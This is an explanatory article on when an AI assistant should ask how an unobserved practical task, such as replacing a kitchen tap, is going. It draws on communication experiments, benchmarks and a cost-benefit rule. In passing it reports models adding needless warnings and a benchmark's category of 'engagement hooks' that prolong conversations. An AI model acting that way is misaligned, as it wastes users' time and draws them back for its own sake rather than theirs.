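# How an AI assistant should check on a task it cannot observe

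## What is a check-in, and why would an assistant need one?

A check-in is an AI assistant's request to hear how a person's work is going or how a step turned out. An assistant needs one when someone asks it how to do a practical job, such as fitting a tap or sealing a bath, and then does the job away from the conversation. The assistant cannot see the work, so if the person misreads a step, or the pipes in the house differ from the ones in the instructions, it finds out only if the person writes back, which may be after the damage has happened.

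Requests like this are common. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) sorted two public collections of chatbot conversations by type of request. How-to advice made up 5.5% of conversations in LMSYS-Chat and 3.4% in WildChat. These shares are only a rough guide to how often people work out of the assistant's sight, because the category includes both physical tasks and tasks done on a computer, and recipes are counted in a separate, small category.

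### Replacing a kitchen tap

Suppose a person wants to replace a kitchen tap and the assistant has an 18-step procedure. In step 3 the person closes the hot and cold water valves under the sink, and in step 5 they disconnect the pipes that feed the old tap. If a valve is still open then, water sprays into the cabinet.

A task can go wrong even when the instructions are good. The person may skip step 3, turn the wrong valve, or turn the right one and find that it no longer seals. *Human-AI collaboration in physical tasks* (Arakawa, 2025) names skipped steps and steps done in the wrong order as mistakes to expect when people try a new recipe or a similar procedure.

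Step 4 guards against all of these. The person opens the old tap, and if both valves have closed, the water runs out and stops. This is the *expected result* of step 3, meaning what the person should see, hear or measure if the step has gone right. Step 4 is a *self-check*, a test in the instructions that the person can apply without replying to the assistant. The assistant can also make this point a *checkpoint*, where the person waits until either of them has confirmed the result. A check-in there would be "Has the water stopped?" Whatever the person tells or shows the assistant in return is a *report*, such as "yes", a photograph of the valves or "it's still dripping".

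The assistant can deliver the 18 steps in three basic ways.

If the assistant gives the steps **all at once**, the person can read ahead and learn about the bucket and the special spanner before turning off the water. They don't have to type anything during the job, but the assistant learns nothing about how it is going unless they run into trouble and return to the chat.

**One step at a time.** The assistant sends a step and waits for a reply before sending the next. For the tap, the user would have to reply 17 times between the first step and the last, many of those times while lying in a cabinet with wet hands. Researchers have often set up instruction this way. *TEACh* (2021) is a collection of dialogues about household tasks in which one person directs another who plays a robot. Its guidelines told the director to wait until the follower had finished each step before giving the next,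 and told the follower to announce each finished step and ask what came next. In the user study for *Generative Tutorial* (2026), participants gave a thumbs-up to move to the next step. The researchers deliberately left out automatic detection of completion so that each person judged when a step was done.

The assistant can send the steps in **blocks with checkpoints**. It sends steps 1 to 4 and asks whether the water is off. It then sends steps 5 to 15, which replace the tap, and asks whether the joints are tight before the person reopens the valves. Then it sends the last three steps. The person replies twice instead of 17 times, at the moments when a mistake would let water out.

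People already give each other instructions in parts. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes an expert helping a novice assemble a pump. The expert names a part, waits for an "okay", and only then explains where it goes. People also break up recipes they give over the telephone, which Clark and Brennan attribute to the limits of immediate memory. Memory matters less in a written chat, where the text stays on the screen. The stronger reason to divide instructions there is that some steps are unsafe to start until an earlier one has succeeded.

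*Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,000 conversations between people at home and an assistant on Amazon's Alexa devices that guided them step by step through cooking and DIY tasks. The most common spoken request was for the next step, and the average user turn was under three words. People who started a task went through about half of its steps with the assistant. We cannot tell from the logs whether those who stopped partway gave up, finished without the device, or had only wanted to look.

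An assistant that gives one step at a time may also learn little from those short turns. When the person says "next," the assistant knows that they want to move on, but not whether the valve is shut. It can wait for a reply after each of the 18 steps and still never ask about a result.

### Clarifying questions and permission requests

Assistants ask questions for other reasons too. A *clarifying question* comes before the work and is about what the person wants, such as "Do you want to keep the old supply pipes or fit new ones?" A *permission request* comes before the assistant acts, as in "Shall I order the spanner?" The person can answer either of these without having touched the sink, but the answer to a check-in depends on what has happened there.

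*MOSAIC* (2024), a robot system for cooking with a person, uses both clarifying questions and permission requests. Its language model is instructed to ask for clarification when the user's request is vague, and its planner gets the user's consent before sending a robot to do a subtask. Neither exchange would show how the person's own share of the cooking was going. *PrISM-Observer* (2024), which describes an assistant that tracks a person's progress through everyday procedures using a smartwatch, suggests a question that would. When the assistant is unsure which step the person has reached, it could ask "What are you doing?" The paper leaves this idea for future work and does not test it.

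A check-in also goes further than the checking that speakers do in any conversation. Clark and Brennan use *grounding* to mean how two speakers establish that they have understood each other well enough for the purpose at hand. On their account, a contribution to a conversation includes both saying something and getting evidence from the listener that the message got through. If the person at the sink writes "OK, the two at the back", the assistant has that evidence, while "Which valves?" is evidence that the message did not get through. But a person can understand the instruction exactly, turn both handles as far as they go, and still have a valve that leaks. The assistant therefore also needs a check-in to find out what happened when the person followed the instruction.

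This difference matters when reading studies of how often assistants ask questions. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) labelled the turns in logs of people talking to language models and in dialogues where a human played the assistant. They counted clarifications, which clear up an ambiguity, separately from follow-ups, which seek more about something the speaker has already understood. Check-ins are closer to follow-ups. Users clarified three times as often as the models and followed up 15.6 times as often.

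Some of that second gap comes from the roles, since the person who wants something has more to ask. Even when a human played the assistant, users followed up 1.7 times as often as their partner. Even by that standard, the models of the time asked very little. However, the count includes more than check-ins, because a request such as "Can you make it longer?" is also a follow-up. Turns can also be hard to classify from a transcript, and much of the early disagreement among the researchers who labelled them was over clarifications and follow-ups.

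Shaikh and colleagues also found that the models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, often by answering questions the user might ask later. A model with this habit would be more likely to send all 18 steps at once.

### What the assistant lacks in a chat

A plumber standing beside a learner can see them reach for the wrong valve, hear them hesitate, and speak before they turn the spanner. As Clark and Brennan note, the two share the same surroundings and can see and hear each other. None of this is true in a typed chat. A chat also lacks continued attention, which Clark and Brennan regard as the most basic evidence that a listener is following. When the person working on the tap goes quiet after step 5, the assistant can't tell whether they are making steady progress, have flooded the kitchen, or have stopped for lunch.

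The cause is how most chat systems work. *Interaction Models*, Thinking Machines' announcement of a research preview, describes today's general-purpose models as turn-based, meaning that the model receives nothing about what the user is doing until the user finishes typing or speaking. The company's own system takes in sound, video and text in slices of a fifth of a second, so its input includes the user's pauses, unlike the input in an ordinary chat.

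The assistant also cannot see how much time passes between messages. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes a model between messages as being in standby, cut off from time. When the next message arrives, the model can estimate the gap only from the length of the text or from a time mentioned in it. Products could put a time on each message, but according to *Before You Continue* (2026), a test of how assistants handle time limits in everyday tasks, widely used chat products do not. At most, the hidden instructions at the start of the conversation give the current date or time. Suppose the new tap sits on a bead of sealant that needs a day to cure. The assistant may receive exactly the same message, "OK, using the sink now", whether the user sends it ten minutes or two days later.

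The assistant also usually speaks only when someone writes to it. Some systems, such as the Thinking Machines preview, can start talking at a time the user has set, but in an ordinary chat the assistant cannot ask about the valves five minutes later. It has to include the check-in with the instructions: "Close both valves, open the old tap, and tell me whether the water stops before you go on." So before the person starts work, the assistant must decide which steps are risky.

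A task is harder for an assistant when another person has to carry out some of the steps, even if the problem is simple and the person cooperates. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured this for telephone support in *τ²-Bench*. They call the setting *dual control* because both the assistant and the user can change the state of the task. For example, the assistant can enable roaming on the account, but only the user can switch off airplane mode on the phone. In the tests, a language model called a *user simulator* plays the user and operates a mock phone. Models' success rate fell by around 20% when they had to guide this user instead of working all the controls themselves.

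The models date from 2025, and newer ones may lose less. But the kitchen is harder than the test, because the mock phone gives a definite reading when the simulated user looks at it, while a person under a sink has to judge whether a slow drip counts as "stopped".

### Asking too much and asking too little

An assistant can check in too often or too rarely. Whether a particular check-in is worth making depends on how disruptive it would be and how much harm an unnoticed error would do.

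An assistant can ask too much by asking questions whose answers it has no use for. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in AI assistants, has a scoring guide for "engagement hooks", which are phrases that prolong a conversation or draw the user back beyond what the user asked for. The guide lists "Try it and let me know!" as an example. That sentence would be an engagement hook after step 18, when the new tap is running and the joints are dry, because no further advice depends on the reply. "Tell me whether the water stops" is useful before step 5, because whether the person should go on depends on the reply. But the two requests sound alike, so a judge that considered only the wording could penalise the useful one as well.

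An assistant asks too little when it lets the person go on even though its advice depends on something it has not been told. *Before You Continue* tested 13 models on conversations in which an early message sets a time limit and a later request ignores it. In one, the user says "Second coat's going on now" and asks only whether to thin it. Some conversations contained no clue to how much time had passed, so the correct reply was to ask. The models asked in 3.7% of the replies that needed the question. Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate, at 16.7%.

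The models did better when the conversation contained the time, but still caught only 30.5% of the cases in which the user was breaking the limit. They could do the arithmetic, since they answered correctly 92.4% of the time when asked directly how much time had passed or remained. The exact percentages are uncertain because the conversations are invented, each model replied only once to each, and the language models that graded the replies agreed only moderately with a human annotator on a sample from the main set. But the lean towards silence is too large to be explained by these limitations, as the models gave a needless warning in only about 2% of cases where the timing was fine. Claude Opus 5 caught far more of the real violations than any other model, 84.9%, but also gave the most needless warnings, in 7% of the harmless cases.

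## What is lost when the instructor cannot see the work?

An assistant in an ordinary chat cannot see the work, and if it sends all the steps at once, it may not hear about the work either. Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, measured the effect of each loss by having pairs of students build 10 Lego models. One student, the director, had the finished model and gave the instructions. The other, the builder, had dozens of loose blocks and could not see the model.

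### Building Lego from instructions

Each model was made of six to eight large blocks and didn't resemble anything familiar, so the director couldn't just say "make a bridge". In 14 pairs, the director could watch the builder's hands and blocks. In another 14, a low barrier hid the blocks from the director, but the two could talk freely. In the last 10, the director, working alone, recorded the instructions on tape, and the builder followed them later, stopping and rewinding at will.

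| What the director had | Pairs | Average time per model | Models with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A view of the blocks and live talk | 14 | 90 seconds | 5 of 140 |
| Live talk only | 14 | 194 seconds | 7 of 140 |
| A tape recorder | 10 | 274 seconds to record, 245 to build | 39 of 100 |

In Clark and Krych's experiment, a barrier that hid the work from the instructor doubled the building time but hardly changed the number of mistakes. When the pairs could talk, every faulty model had just one block out of place. Compared with builders who talked across the barrier, those who worked from recorded instructions got about eight times as many models wrong, and they chose or placed 12.5% of the blocks wrongly rather than 0.8%.

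Pairs with the barrier were slower because they had to put into words what the other pairs could see. They used 450 words per model, compared with 213 for pairs with a clear view. In one exchange across the barrier, the builder asked which yellow blocks the director meant, then mentioned that a green block was still not attached. The director had not asked about the green block and could not have known about it. In a similar exchange without the barrier, the builder said nothing. The director watched the block go into place and started on the next instruction.

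Clark and Krych also timed one model block by block, separating the time it took to get a block into the right place from the time the pair then spent checking it. Checking took 5% of the time when the director could see and 21% when the director could not. Since each block also took about 2.5 times as long without a view, checking accounts for roughly a third of the extra time. The rest went on longer descriptions and on getting the block to the right place. Instructions are also harder to give without a view, so a check-in can make up for only part of what the instructor loses.

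Directors who could see the work could also stop a mistake before the builder made it. Builders often held a block just above the spot where they thought it belonged, and the director usually said "yes" or "no" within a second. If the answer was "no", the builder tried another spot. In 16 recordings that Clark and Krych studied closely, builders held a block over a first position 73 times and moved it to a new one 61 times. Chat has no check this quick, and the nearest equivalent is to check in before a step instead of after it, such as by asking the person to stand the new tap in its hole and say whether the handle clears the wall before they tighten the nut.

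A view also lets the instructor notice when a partner acknowledges an instruction without acting on it. One director told her partner to take a green piece. The builder said "m-hm" but did not move, so the director described the piece again. The builder nodded, said "m-hm" again, and reached for the piece only after the next instruction. If the director had been behind a barrier or in a chat, she would have taken the "m-hm" as a sign of progress.

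The benefit came from seeing the work rather than the other person. Clark and Krych hid the partners' faces from each other with a second, higher barrier in half of the live trials, and this made no measurable difference to the partners' speed.

### From Lego to an assistant

Working with a clear view is like having an assistant that watches through a live camera. Working with the barrier is closest to having an assistant that gives one step at a time and hears how each step turned out. The pairs with the barrier were accurate because the builders described what they had done. An assistant that waits for a reply after every step but gets only "next" would be slow, as those pairs were, without the same protection against errors.

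The recordings correspond to sending all 18 steps for the tap to a person who never writes back. In a real chat the person can ask questions, which the builders with a recording could not do. The experiment did not test sending the steps in blocks with checkpoints. The results would probably fall between those for the barrier and those for the recording, but exactly where must depend on whether the checkpoints come at the steps that go wrong.

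The 39 faulty models probably overstate the risk of sending everything at once, because the directors were students improvising descriptions of shapes that have no names. Clark and Krych point out that professional writers get no immediate feedback either, yet people seem to understand them, apparently because the writers have learned how to write and revise for a reader who can't answer. An assistant that writes out a well-known procedure is in a better position than someone improvising into a tape recorder.

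The quality of the instructions seems to have mattered a great deal. Among the directors who recorded their instructions, the number of faulty models ranged from two to all 10. Clark and Krych gave the worst set of recordings to a second builder, who got nine models wrong, compared with the first builder's 10. This is only one case, but it suggests that most of the fault lay in the instructions rather than the builder. An assistant whose steps are unclear should rewrite them before it adds check-ins.

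The design also favoured live talk. After each live model, the experimenter came back and showed both partners any mistakes, so a director could learn that a certain way of describing a corner did not work. The recording directors went from one model to the next without hearing how any had turned out. Some of the gap between 5% and 39% may come from this feedback rather than from conversation during the building.

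The builders also couldn't check their own work, because they didn't know what the model should look like. An assistant can tell a person fitting a tap what result to expect from each step. A good self-check like this might prevent many of the errors that the recordings produced, even if the person never replies. The experiment did not test this, because none of the directors had a picture to give the builders.

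However, the time would probably more than double in a chat. The pairs with the barrier could speak while their hands were busy and got immediate answers. A person under a sink has to dry their hands, find the phone, and type.

### When the view is late or missing

Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2004), in *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology*, found much the same effect with an on-screen puzzle. A helper could see the finished puzzle, and a worker moved the pieces. Each of the 12 pairs worked under three conditions: the helper saw the worker's screen without delay, saw it three seconds late, or did not see it. The puzzles took 52.3 seconds on average with an immediate view, 69.6 with a delayed view, and 76.7 with none. The pairs solved the vast majority of the puzzles correctly, so here too the missing view mainly slowed down people who could talk.

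A three-second delay removed most of the benefit of seeing the work, and Gergle and colleagues treat the late view as no better than none. The view helped most when the pieces kept changing colour, which soon made a description like "the red one" wrong. Gergle and colleagues expect delay to matter less when the objects stay as they are. Photographs in a chat arrive much later than three seconds, so a photograph of a pan of caramel may not be useful, but one of a closed valve is still useful a minute later.

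Their recordings also show that the helper and the worker were about equally likely to say that a piece was in the right place when the helper could see the work. When the helper could not see it, this became mainly the worker's job, and workers also said more often whether they had understood. The worker's own screen was the same in every condition, so these changes must have been for the helper's benefit.

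This is encouraging for an assistant, since it suggests that people report more when they know their partner can't see. But the experimenters told each pair before every trial whether the helper would have a view, and the worker was talking to a person. Users of an assistant may not think about what it can see, or may see no point in describing their work to it. The Alexa users in the previous section averaged under three words per turn and did not describe their work in any detail. It may help if the assistant says at the start that it can't see the job and needs to hear about certain steps.

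Both of these experiments used puzzles, but seeing the work seems to save time in real repairs too. Gergle and colleagues describe an earlier study in which one person guided another through bicycle repairs. The pairs were substantially faster when they worked side by side than when they spoke over an audio link.

### Why an instructor asks too little

Directors who could not see the blocks made up for it by asking questions. Krych and Clark (1997) note in *Coordinating Hands, Eyes, and Voice*, a first short report of the Lego experiment, that these directors often checked on the result even after the builder had finished. To do so, they needed some doubt that their instructions had worked. Instructors who feel sure they were clear have less reason to ask, and people tend to be more confident of this than they should be.

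Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, tested whether speakers can tell when they have been understood. Each speaker said sentences with more than one meaning, such as "Angela killed the man with the gun", tried to convey one of the meanings through their delivery, and then guessed whether the listener had understood. According to the Chicago Maroon, the student newspaper at the researchers' university, the 40 speakers thought they had succeeded 72% of the time, but the listeners had understood 61% of the time. The speakers overestimated how clear they had been even though they knew the sentences were ambiguous.

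In a second experiment, 37 people who knew which meaning each speaker intended listened to recordings of the speakers. They estimated the success rate at only 56%, so knowing the right answer does not by itself make a sentence seem clear. Keysar's explanation is that speaking takes effort, and that speakers overestimate how much the pauses and stresses they are aware of adding help the listener. The original listeners were just as confident when they had misunderstood, so asking them "Was that clear?" would have helped the speaker very little.

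*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), a larger study, found a wider gap. In it, 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers did a similar task with four possible meanings for each phrase. Listeners picked the right meaning 44% of the time, but speakers believed the figure was 70% and listeners believed it was 85%. In 61% of cases both thought the message had got through, so neither would have had a reason to ask a question, and in nearly half of those cases both were wrong.

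Both studies used deliberately ambiguous phrases, and the listeners could not reply, so people should understand ordinary instructions more often than these percentages suggest. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* applies its results directly to one-way messages such as emails, and only tentatively to conversation. A list of 18 steps that the person has not yet answered is also a one-way message.

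Conversation does not always remove the problem. The same researchers cite a study of hospital interns handing over their patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of the patients, the incoming intern did not identify what the departing intern considered the most important information, yet the interns rated the handovers highly. Replies can also mislead. In another of their examples, a man named Bassok spelled out his surname for a travel agent, who took the last two letters for the word "OK", replied "OK", and sent him a ticket in the name of Bass.

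We can be less sure that an AI assistant overestimates its own clarity, because these experiments tested people. A language model may ask few questions for different reasons, such as how its developers trained it. But a person still reads the assistant's instructions, and the listeners in the Mandarin study were even more overconfident than the speakers. An assistant therefore can't count on the person to notice a misunderstanding and ask about it.

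A little knowledge may make this worse. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, Italian speakers overestimated their understanding of Spanish, which is close to Italian, more than their understanding of a Chinese dialect. By analogy, someone who half knows the names of plumbing parts might be less likely to ask about an instruction than someone who knows none, though the study's participants weren't following instructions.

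### Guiding a user through a phone repair

The human instructors in these experiments had a partner who wanted to help them and could talk freely. *τ²-Bench*, the telephone-support test from the previous section, measures how well AI systems do in a similar position. Barres and colleagues published it in June 2025. Its telecom tasks closely resemble the check-in problem because the assistant, called the agent in the paper, can't see or touch the phone.

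The simulated customer has no service, no mobile data, or picture messages that won't send. The agent has 13 tools for looking up and changing the customer's account. The customer has 30 tools on the mock phone, half for reading its state and half for changing it. Barres and colleagues built each task by combining small faults, such as airplane mode being on, and used 114 of the 2,285 combinations. A program inspects the final state to decide whether the problem is solved. The quality and number of the agent's questions affect its score only if they affect whether the phone works.

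The formal model behind the test is a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*. In a Markov decision process, the next state of the situation depends only on its current state and the action taken. "Partially observable" means that nobody sees the whole state, and "decentralised" means that several players each choose what to do based on what they have seen so far.

In the telecom test, the state consists of the company's records, the condition of the phone, and everything the two players have done and said. On each turn, one player either uses a tool or sends the other player a message. Only the player who uses a tool sees its output. The players share a score, which depends on the state they reach.

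Suppose the user looks at the phone's status bar and sees an airplane symbol. The agent doesn't know this until the user sends a message about it. That message is a report, and asking for it is a check-in. The simulated user is also meant to use its tools when the agent asks, not to plan its own repair. Unlike the builder who mentioned the loose green block, it can't be relied on to volunteer what the agent needs to know.

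Barres and colleagues compared three conditions:

- In the *default* condition, the agent talks to the user, who operates the phone.
- In the *no-user* condition, the agent gets a written summary of the problem and operates everything itself, including the phone.
- In the *oracle plan* condition, the agent still has to work through the user, but it starts with the full list of actions that will solve the problem.

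OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks in the default condition, 18 percentage points fewer than in the no-user condition. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 42%, 25 points fewer than with no user. Both models did better with the oracle plan than without it, and o4-mini gained more. So in the default condition, they had trouble working out what was wrong with the phone as well as getting the user to fix it.

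Default success also fell close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. The advantage of having no user shrank from 30 or 40 points on shorter tasks to under 20 on longer ones, because the models often failed at long repairs even when they controlled the phone themselves.

The 18 and 25 points can't be attributed only to the agent's inability to see the phone, because the no-user condition changes much more than that. The agent no longer has to find out what the problem is, because the written summary states both the problem and what would count as success. It doesn't have to explain a step, wait for someone to carry it out, or keep track of who has done what. It also avoids user mistakes, and in 3 of 50 telecom conversations the simulated user made an error serious enough to prevent success. Sierra, the company behind the test, lists communicating instructions, waiting for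 feedback and updating the strategy as separate places where a task can fail in *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios*. The score counts all of these failures in the same way.

None of the three conditions isolates the effect of the agent being unable to see the screen. That would require a condition in which the user still operates the phone but the agent can read its screen directly, the equivalent of removing the barrier between the Lego builders. If the agent then regained most of the lost points, better check-ins would be the obvious remedy; otherwise, the problem would be how it gives instructions or coordinates the work.

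The students in the Lego pairs took twice as long when the instructor could not see the work, but they made hardly any more mistakes because they kept talking until they were satisfied. The models of early 2025 finished fewer tasks when they had to work through someone else, which suggests that they were worse than the students at using conversation to make up for what they could not see.

Those scores are out of date. On Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, the leading models of 2026 reach about 99% with the simulated user, although *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, shows that small models can still do badly. There seems to be no published no-user comparison for the newer models, and the 2026 conference version of the paper by Barres and colleagues still gives the original drop of about 20%. But a model that solves 99% of the tasks while guiding a user could gain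 at most one percentage point by operating the phone itself, so for the best models, the gap that Barres and colleagues measured on these tasks has almost disappeared.

The loss may not have disappeared for a beginner with a real tap. Barres and colleagues say that their test does not explicitly model the gap between an expert and a novice, where the expert has to work out how the novice pictures the problem and explain it accordingly. A phone's settings also have names on the screen, so the agent and the user can use the same words for them. The Lego directors had no such names for their shapes, and a person looking at the pipes under an unfamiliar sink may not have them either.

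## When is a check-in worth the interruption?

An assistant that asks about every step will catch more mistakes, but each question interrupts the person's work. A check-in is worth making when the loss it is likely to prevent outweighs the trouble it causes. Nobody seems to have measured both the loss and the trouble for home repairs, but comparing them still shows which facts about a step matter.

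### A rule for a single check-in

In step 3 of the tap job, the person closes the two valves under the sink. Leave out step 4, the self-check, for now, and suppose the assistant is deciding whether to ask about the valves before the person disconnects the pipes. The decision depends on six quantities, with all costs in minutes of the person's time:

- *p* is the chance that something is already wrong, here that a valve still lets water through.
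- *s* is the chance that the report reveals the fault if there is one. It has to allow for people who never reply.
- *L* is the extra loss if the fault comes to light later instead of now.
- *f* is the false-alarm rate, the chance that the report suggests a fault when nothing is wrong.
- *F* is the cost of a false alarm.
- *c* is the interruption cost.

If the assistant doesn't ask, the expected loss is *p·L*. If it asks, a fault can still slip past the report, which adds an expected loss of *p*·(1 − *s*)·*L*. A false alarm adds (1 − *p*)·*f·F*, and the person pays *c* whatever the answer. Subtracting the loss with the question from the loss without it gives the rule. The assistant should ask if

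*p·s·L* − (1 − *p*)·*f·F* > *c*

The left-hand side is the *value of information*, the expected improvement in the outcome from learning something before acting.

*L* counts only the time that the delay adds. It leaves out the time spent fixing a leaking valve, which the person has to do whenever they find it, but includes the time spent mopping the floor and drying out the cabinet. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for the reverse case, in which an AI agent does the work and a person checks it. Its search for the best moments to check leaves out the time it takes to explain a correction, because the person has to explain it sooner or later.

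The figures in this valve example are invented to show the calculation. Suppose a report would reveal a leak 80% of the time (*s* = 0.8) and an undiscovered leak would waste 40 minutes (*L* = 40). In 5% of the jobs where both valves are sound, water left in the pipe dribbles out and the person reports a leak (*f* = 0.05). They then spend four minutes closing the main stopcock unnecessarily (*F* = 4). Answering the question takes one minute (*c* = 1).

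If the chance of a leaking valve is 5%, the expected saving is 0.05 × 0.8 × 40 = 1.6 minutes. False alarms reduce this by 0.95 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.19 minutes, leaving about 1.41. That is more than one minute, so the assistant should ask. If the chance is 2%, the same calculation gives about 0.44 minutes, so the assistant should not ask. The net saving equals one minute when the chance is about 3.7%.

With the other values unchanged, different people and different faults give very different answers:

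| Situation | *p* | *L* | Net gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valves, person with some experience | 5% | 40 minutes | +0.4 minutes |
| Valves, experienced person | 2% | 40 minutes | −0.6 minutes |
| Valves, beginner | 15% | 40 minutes | +3.6 minutes |
| Valves, experienced person with a neighbour's ceiling below | 2% | 200 minutes | +2.0 minutes |
| New tap slightly crooked | 30% | 2 minutes | −0.7 minutes |

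The crooked tap is the most likely fault in the table, but it is the least worth asking about because straightening it later takes hardly any longer than doing it now.

Because the rule averages over outcomes, it treats a small chance of a disaster as equal to a larger chance of a nuisance. It also requires measuring every harm and inconvenience in the same unit, and nobody can sensibly convert an electric shock into minutes. Where a mistake could injure someone, the assistant should make the step a checkpoint without doing the calculation, or tell the person to call a professional. The rule also covers only one check-in at a time, but in a long task the best place for one check depends on where the others are, which the next section discusses.

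### Which steps deserve a check-in

An assistant in a conversation won't have exact values for these quantities, but it can often tell which way they lean.

*L* is large when the next step is dangerous, such as disconnecting a pipe while the valve is open, or irreversible, such as cutting a worktop. It is also large when the person wouldn't notice the error without being asked. They would notice a spraying joint within seconds, so a check-in would save little time, but a slow leak at the back of the cabinet can rot the wood for months. An error that is hard to notice is also hard to report, which lowers *s*. If the assistant asks "Is the joint tight?", the person will probably say yes even if it is leaking slowly. The assistant would do better to ask them to dry the joint, wait five minutes, and press a tissue against it.

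*p* is higher when the user is a novice. Novices may also be worse at judging a result, but asking them can still be worthwhile. For the beginner in the table, asking would save nearly two minutes on average even if the report revealed a leak only half the time.

The assistant may also doubt its own instruction. It may know how sink valves usually work but not whether this sink has any. It should account for that doubt in *p* as much as for the person's inexperience, since the instruction may fail even if the person follows it carefully.

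Sometimes nothing has gone wrong, but the next instruction depends on the result. If the old nut came loose, the person can lift the tap out, but if it has seized, they need penetrating oil first. Here *p* is the chance that the result differs from what the assistant would otherwise assume, and *L* is the loss from following the wrong instructions. A check-in has no value if every possible answer leads to the same next instruction, as with "Try it and let me know!" after the last step.

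Timing matters most when a step is irreversible. Suppose the person is cutting a hole for the tap in a new worktop, there is a 2% chance that they have marked it in the wrong place, and ruining the worktop would be as bad as losing 600 minutes. With the earlier values for the other quantities, a check-in before the cut is worth about 9.4 minutes. After the cut, a check-in can no longer save the worktop, only the work of fitting a tap in the wrong place, say 10 minutes. Even if the person's report were certain to reveal the mistake, the expected saving would be 0.2 minutes, and false alarms would cancel nearly all of it.

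A check after an irreversible step can still help if the damage is growing. Someone who has turned on the water with a joint still loose can't undo the first splash, but they can close the valve before the water reaches the floor below.

### When a self-check is enough

With step 4 restored, the instructions have the person open the old tap and close the main stopcock if the water keeps running. Suppose this self-check catches 70% of leaking valves, takes half a minute, and raises false alarms as often as the check-in did. At a 5% chance of a leak, it saves a net average of 0.7 minutes, compared with 0.4 for the check-in. The self-check saves more time even though it catches fewer leaks, because the person doesn't have to type.

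The assistant could still ask about the valves after the self-check finds nothing, but a leak is then less likely. In 1,000 such jobs, 50 have a leaking valve. The self-check detects 35 of these and misses 15. It also raises about 48 false alarms among the other 950 jobs and correctly finds nothing wrong in about 902. So when the self-check finds nothing, there is a leak in about 15 of 917 jobs, or 1.6%, which is below the 3.7% at which asking becomes worth the interruption.

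Even that comparison overstates the value of the extra check-in, because someone who has just decided that a slow drip counts as "stopped" will usually give the same answer when asked "Has the water stopped?" A check-in adds more when it provides evidence the self-check lacked, such as a photograph the assistant can examine. It can also help when people are likely to skip the self-check, since they have to look before they can answer honestly.

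On the same figures, a second check on the valves becomes worthwhile once a leak found late would set the person back more than about an hour and a half. The self-check is probably enough in a ground-floor kitchen with a tiled floor, but in a flat with a neighbour below, the assistant should also ask about the result.

### What an interruption costs

The one minute in the example covers only reading the question and typing an answer. Interruptions also have other effects, which psychologists have measured by stopping people partway through a task and giving them something else to do.

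In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick gave people a task that required them to keep their place in a sequence of steps. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds, about as long as a single step, doubled the rate of *sequence errors*, in which people repeat or skip a step. Interruptions of 4.4 seconds tripled it. The interruptions did not increase mistakes in carrying out the correct step.

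Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2025), in *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, found much the same pattern. Psychology students made six quick judgements about digits, such as whether a digit was odd or even, in a fixed order. On some rounds they had to stop and sort letters into vowels and consonants for two or four seconds. The next judgement after an interruption took 1,857 milliseconds on average, compared with 1,311 for the same judgement without one, and sequence errors rose from 1.5% to 7.3%.

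Half a second matters little in a kitchen, but losing one's place can lead to a skipped step, which can flood the cabinet. A check-in can therefore cause the kind of error it is meant to catch. If stopping to reply made the person 1 percentage point more likely to skip a step, and that mistake also wasted 40 minutes, the check-in would lose 0.4 minutes on average. That would cancel almost all of the 0.41 minutes gained by the check-in on the valves at *p* = 5%.

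A list of steps may not keep people from losing their place after an interruption. Hirsch and colleagues put a reminder of the order back on the screen after each interruption, and people still lost their place. *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning* reports that in another step-by-step procedure, people made sequence errors at a rate of 22.3% after long interruptions and 6.8% after short ones, whether or not they had an acronym to help them remember the steps. Neither aid named the next step, but an assistant can do so in its reply: "Good, the water is off. Go on to step 5 and disconnect the hot pipe."

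*Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* says in a review passage that people often forget to resume a task after an interruption. Someone who picks up the phone to answer a check-in may also find other messages waiting. If they forget to return to a plumbing job when the water is off and the old pipes are still attached, the job is only delayed, but forgetting a half-tightened joint is worse.

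It is uncertain how far these results apply to check-ins. In the experiments by Hirsch and colleagues, the interrupting task had nothing to do with the main one. A question about the valves keeps the person thinking about the job and may help them remember where they were. But typing a reply takes much longer than four seconds. It seems safest to assume that check-ins cause some sequence errors, but not to assume the same percentages.

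Timing also matters. Hirsch and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which interrupting people between subtasks did less harm than interrupting them during one. The usual explanation is that people have less to hold in mind between subtasks. For the tap, it would be better to check in after both valves are closed than while the person is holding a washer in place with one hand.

However, some boundaries are better than others. Hirsch and colleagues expected people to group the six judgements into two sets of three, so that an interruption between the sets would do the least harm. People did seem to group them that way. An interruption just before the last judgement of the first set was the most disruptive, adding 639 milliseconds. But an interruption between the sets added 515 milliseconds, no better than the 485 added by one after the first judgement.

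Good timing may help people's mood more than their speed. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey used a model of the task to predict the best and worst moments to interrupt it. As Hirsch and colleagues summarise the study, one group watched videos of the task and marked where its parts began and ended, and a new group was then interrupted at different points. Interruptions at the predicted best moments caused less annoyance and frustration, but people didn't resume the task any faster. An assistant deciding whether to interrupt should consider annoyance as well as time. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, measured annoyance, anxiety, time and errors in an experiment with 50 people.

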